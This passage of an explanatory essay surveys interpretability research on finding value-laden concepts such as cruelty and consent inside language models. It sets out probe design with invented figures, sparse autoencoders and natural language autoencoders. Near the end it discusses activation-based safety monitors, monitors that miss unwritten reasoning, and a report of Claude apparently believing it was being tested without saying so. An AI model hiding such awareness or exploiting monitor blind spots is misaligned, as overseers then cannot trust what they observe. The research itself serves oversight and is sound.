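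The good-to-bad pattern that Scherbakov and colleagues found across their vectors is a candidate for e. If it makes up 24 per cent of the cruelty vector's squared length, about the same as its share across all the vectors, removing it leaves a vector with a cosine of √0.76, or 0.87, with the original. That seems to support Hare and Blackburn, but what remains may be mostly topic and vocabulary. Evaluative information could also remain in other directions, as gender information did in word embeddings after researchers removed the gender direction.

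For a fairer test, researchers could label acts only for descriptive features, such as how much pain they caused, how long the pain lasted and whether anyone intended it, and then check whether any combination of these features predicts which new acts people call cruel. Even success would not fully settle the question, because people's evaluations may influence which features they think to label.

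### Ghosts, trees and the pointers problem

A detector for a value also needs something to detect. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) describes an AI that learns what people want by asking them to rank possible worlds shown in pictures. People rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want genocide kept out of the news, when they want it not to happen.

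People care about how things really are, including things they will never observe, such as the happiness of strangers. But their own concepts define what they care about. Happiness, trees and other people are variables in a person's model of the world, and the person infers them from what they see and hear. (Wentworth calls them latent variables, but they are unrelated to the latents of a sparse autoencoder.) The pointers problem is that an AI with a different model has to work out what, if anything, these variables correspond to.

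Some variables in a person's model of the world correspond to nothing real. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, and not just seem happy, but ghosts don't exist. If an AI adopts that person's model, it will make bad predictions. If it uses a better model, "the happiness of ghosts" may have no meaning in it. The concept of a tree is easier to locate. Wentworth argues that even an alien could recognise the pattern, because you can learn something about other trees by examining one.

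Most details of a small part of the world make no difference further away. For example, somebody across a field can see an oak's height and shape, but not where each of its molecules is. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, described in an April 2021 post, is that everyday human concepts are roughly summaries of the information that does matter at a distance, and that many different kinds of learner would arrive at the same ones.

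A model that predicts people's behaviour might learn some of the concepts in human values. For example, whether somebody consented to an operation affects whether they later thank the surgeon, complain or sue. Representing consent therefore helps the model predict what they will do, even though consent exists only because people treat certain acts as giving permission. Predicting who will leave food on a grave similarly requires a concept of ghosts, but here the model represents people's beliefs about ghosts, and pleasing someone who holds those beliefs is different from pleasing a ghost.

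In a 2023 review of the hypothesis, Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that the theorems proved so far fell short of its main claims, and they asked for more experiments. The hypothesis is also hard to use for locating a particular concept, because several neighbouring concepts may be equally useful for prediction. For example, legal consent predicts lawsuits and felt willingness predicts resentment, so a good learner would probably represent both, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

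Another objection is that a capable AI will understand human concepts anyway, and that the hard part is building a training signal that picks out the right one. The reply is that this is part of the same problem, because people have to be able to identify the right variable even if it exists somewhere in the AI. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) says that readers had been treating several related problems as the main one, which may explain some of the disagreement.

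### Predicting values from other values

There may be fewer values to locate than it seems. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about many outcomes without ever having a chance to show it. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because he can infer this from more basic values, such as health. He argues that human values therefore have a rational structure, which an AI could use to predict unfamiliar values from familiar ones.

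In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x<sub>i</sub>)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the impact on another outcome x is the difference that o makes to its expected value:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x|o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|o)] − [V(x)P(x|¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x|¬o)]

In his example, Miriam values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. Suppose she rates flu at −100 and no flu at 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 15 to 5 per cent. The expected value is then −5 with the vaccine and −15 without it, so the impact is 10. If she believed she was immune, the impact would be zero.

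This also makes some social values more predictable. Somebody who knows what a green hat implies in China, and that a guest doesn't want to insult the host, can predict that the guest will want to give something else. But the scorpion is an easy case, because nearly everybody shares the values behind it. When people avoid a food purely because it is forbidden, they value avoiding it for its own sake, and r(o) has to come from somewhere else. Disputes about fairness or consent are often about r(o) too.

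The formula uses the person's own probabilities, which brings back the pointers problem. Suppose a man values a ghost's contentment at 10 and believes that an offering raises its chance from 0.2 to 0.9. The offering is worth 7 to him, but an AI that doesn't believe in ghosts has no probabilities of its own to use in the formula. De Font-Reaulx discusses a smoker who wrongly thinks smoking is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should act on what the smoker wants or on what he would want if he knew better.

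### Having the concept, making the judgment, caring

Even a direction in a model's activations that responds cleanly to cruelty would not show whether the model tends to act cruelly or to condemn cruelty. A sadist and a judge in a cruelty trial both need an accurate concept of cruelty, and they might agree about every case.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes concepts, propositions and attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it may be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. Knowing which proposition it represents doesn't reveal the model's attitude to it, because the model could believe it, have it as a goal or suppose it for the sake of argument. A model that believes a certain group is often refused loans is very different from one that aims to refuse that group loans. Chalmers uses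 "goal" loosely enough for a thermostat to have one, so the argument doesn't depend on whether models have minds.

For cruelty, this means three separate questions, and they need different evidence:

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the model represent cruelty? | a direction that responds to varied cruel acts and affects the model's answers about them |
| Does it judge that this act is cruel? | scores and answers that follow the right person when the roles change |
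| Does it care? | choices that avoid cruelty at some cost, when nobody has mentioned it |

A cruelty direction will probably respond to a story in which a nurse stops a guard from beating a prisoner. The researcher then has to find out whether the model represents the guard or the nurse as cruel, for example by swapping their roles. *BACH-V*'s integrity direction appeared to respond to honest and dishonest critics alike, so it may represent the concept of integrity without representing who has it.

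Correct judgments don't imply caring either, since models identify a taboo and then help a user break it. Caring may also be hard to see in activations. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. A model with a strong standing tendency to avoid cruelty might show no sign of it in its activations while correcting a spreadsheet.

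Chalmers proposes the long-term aim of "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes. A log of active concepts alone would not be enough for a safety monitor, since it might contain the same entries for an agent planning a theft and one preventing it.

### Consent from start to finish

No single study seems to include every step of a careful search for a value-laden concept. Here is how such a search might go for consent, with invented figures.

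Researchers first have to say whose definition they are using. A hospital may count a patient as consenting only if the patient is able to decide, understands the operation, is free to refuse and has said yes. A website may count a click on "I agree" as consent to terms that almost nobody reads. The public rule may also differ from the one people enforce, as with the rule about tardy pupils in Haslanger's example. If researchers choose the hospital's written rule, their results will be about that concept, and they shouldn't describe a mismatch with the website's concept as an error by the model.

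Next come the opposites. Consent can fail because somebody refuses, because they believe a lie or because they are under threat. Imagine a network that represents each situation with three numbers, for whether the person signalled agreement, understood the proposal and was free to refuse. Subtracting each failure from proper consent gives three contrast vectors, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles to each other. These are the scores:

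| Situation | Position | Consent minus refusal | Consent minus deception | Consent minus threat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper consent | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusal | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Yes, after a lie | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Yes, under threat | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A researcher who used only refusal as the opposite would identify every refusal but miss every case of deception and threat. The sum, with a cut-off of 2.5, gets all four right. A real network won't separate the cases this cleanly, but the cosines between the three vectors would show how much they have in common.

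Examples of consent might have in common only that people approve of them. The comparison therefore needs harmful acts with consent, such as two friends agreeing to rob a shop, and harmless acts without it, such as watering a neighbour's plants unasked. It should also include related values such as privacy, because a model can represent values that sound distinct in nearly the same way, as with loyalty and authority in the study of moral foundations.

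The researchers remove the cues by rewriting the examples without "consent", "agree", "permission" and similar words. They also make pairs that share most of their wording. "After reading the leaflet and asking two questions, Mara put her name at the bottom" describes consent, while "After her manager mentioned redundancies, Mara put her name at the bottom" probably doesn't. They then train a classifier on the same examples using only word counts, and credit the probe only for what it gets right beyond this baseline.

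The researchers then test the probe on unfamiliar cases. If its training examples came from hospitals and contracts, the tests could involve a borrowed bicycle, a photograph posted online and an AI agent that deletes a user's files. To test it in other cultures, the researchers need local annotators as well as translations. In some places, a family may decide about an elderly parent's treatment, and people may regard the son's signature as consent. A low score would then match the hospital's definition but not the local one. If the researchers have labels for both definitions, they can tell which one the probe's scores match and whether naming the place changes them.

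Steering a well-behaved agent along a consent direction could make it less careful, which is the opposite of what a developer who thought of the direction as a value would expect. The direction presumably represents the presence of consent, so strengthening it might make the agent act as though it already had permission. An agent that cared about consent and believed it had none would stop and ask. Researchers should write down their predictions in advance, use questions whose correct answers are "no" as often as "yes", and compare the effects with those of random directions and a direction for approval. They should also remove the consent direction and test whether the model can still tell consent from its absence.

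Last, the researchers report how the annotators disagreed. If half of them think clicking "I agree" without reading is consent and half think it isn't, the average label is 0.5, the same as if all of them were unsure. When a share p of annotators says yes to a case, no detector can match a randomly chosen annotator on it more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. That limit is one half here, and it would be unfair to blame the probe for it.

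Disagreement between labellers can also be systematic. A probe might match 90 per cent of the labels from people who accept a click as consent and 55 per cent of those from people who don't. It would then detect the first group's concept well but hardly detect the second's. If the groups are equal in size, pooling their labels gives 72.5 per cent, which makes the probe look like a mediocre detector of a single concept. Building a contrast vector from each group's labels would show whether the model represents both concepts.

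If the probe passes all these tests, the model represents consent in the hospital's sense. To find out whether consent also affects the model's choices, the researchers could give it a task in which asking the user for permission takes extra time or lowers its score, never mention consent, and see whether it asks.

### Which tools suit the job

For a concept researchers can already describe, such as consent, a probe or contrast vector is usually a better choice than a sparse autoencoder. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large evaluations. In one, on 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's latents did no better than classifiers that used the activations directly. In the other, on 500 concepts, prompting a language model worked better than a sparse autoencoder for detecting a concept and for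 steering towards it. Imperfect reconstruction probably explains part of these results, because the latents contain less information than the activations they came from.

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are still useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. For example, researchers have used them to find what predicts whether people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge some newer positive results for known concepts. A sparse autoencoder could help explain the consent probe's mistakes. If the latents most active on wrongly flagged passages represented legal language, that would reveal a cue the researchers forgot to remove.

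Single neurons are also more useful than older work suggested. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without any labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered about as well as trained methods. That makes them an easy first attempt at a monitor, though it doesn't show that any neuron is dedicated to harm.

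The large laboratories have meanwhile become more interested in uses like these. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned from reverse-engineering networks to problems that bear more directly on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a monitor that only reads written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey wants better monitors that inspect activations, but doesn't consider them reliable enough yet to be the main safeguard.

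Some newer tools, such as the Jacobian lens, turn activations into words. The lens applies one linear map at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they call the result preliminary. Even with this version, a readout such as "permission" would identify only a concept.

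Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences, which looks much closer to thought logging. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models together. One turns an activation h into a description z, and the other turns z back into an activation ĥ. Training makes

|h − ĥ|²

as small as possible on average. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be true. What keeps it readable is mainly that both models start by learning from summaries that Claude wrote of the original texts.

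The descriptions do have some connection to the model's behavior. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, its description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then switched to rhymes such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The researchers also used the tool to find cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

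But the descriptions often contain false statements, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that claims in the Opus 4.6 version were plausible 64 per cent of the time when they concerned a theme, 28 per cent when they concerned an entity such as a person, and 24 per cent when they concerned a detail. The same post describes a version for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained from deliberately false summaries. Although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible, it reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal version, accounting for 68 per cent of the variance compared with 70. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information. The experiment shows that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, though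 it used an old model and a fifth of the usual training documents, so larger systems may do better.

This is a particular problem for value-laden concepts, because phrases with very different meanings can share a theme and differ in a detail, as "she agreed" and "she was made to agree" do, or "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. A monitor could treat repeated mentions of pressure or secrecy as a reason to look more closely, then use a probe trained on cases of threat and deception to check whether consent was missing.
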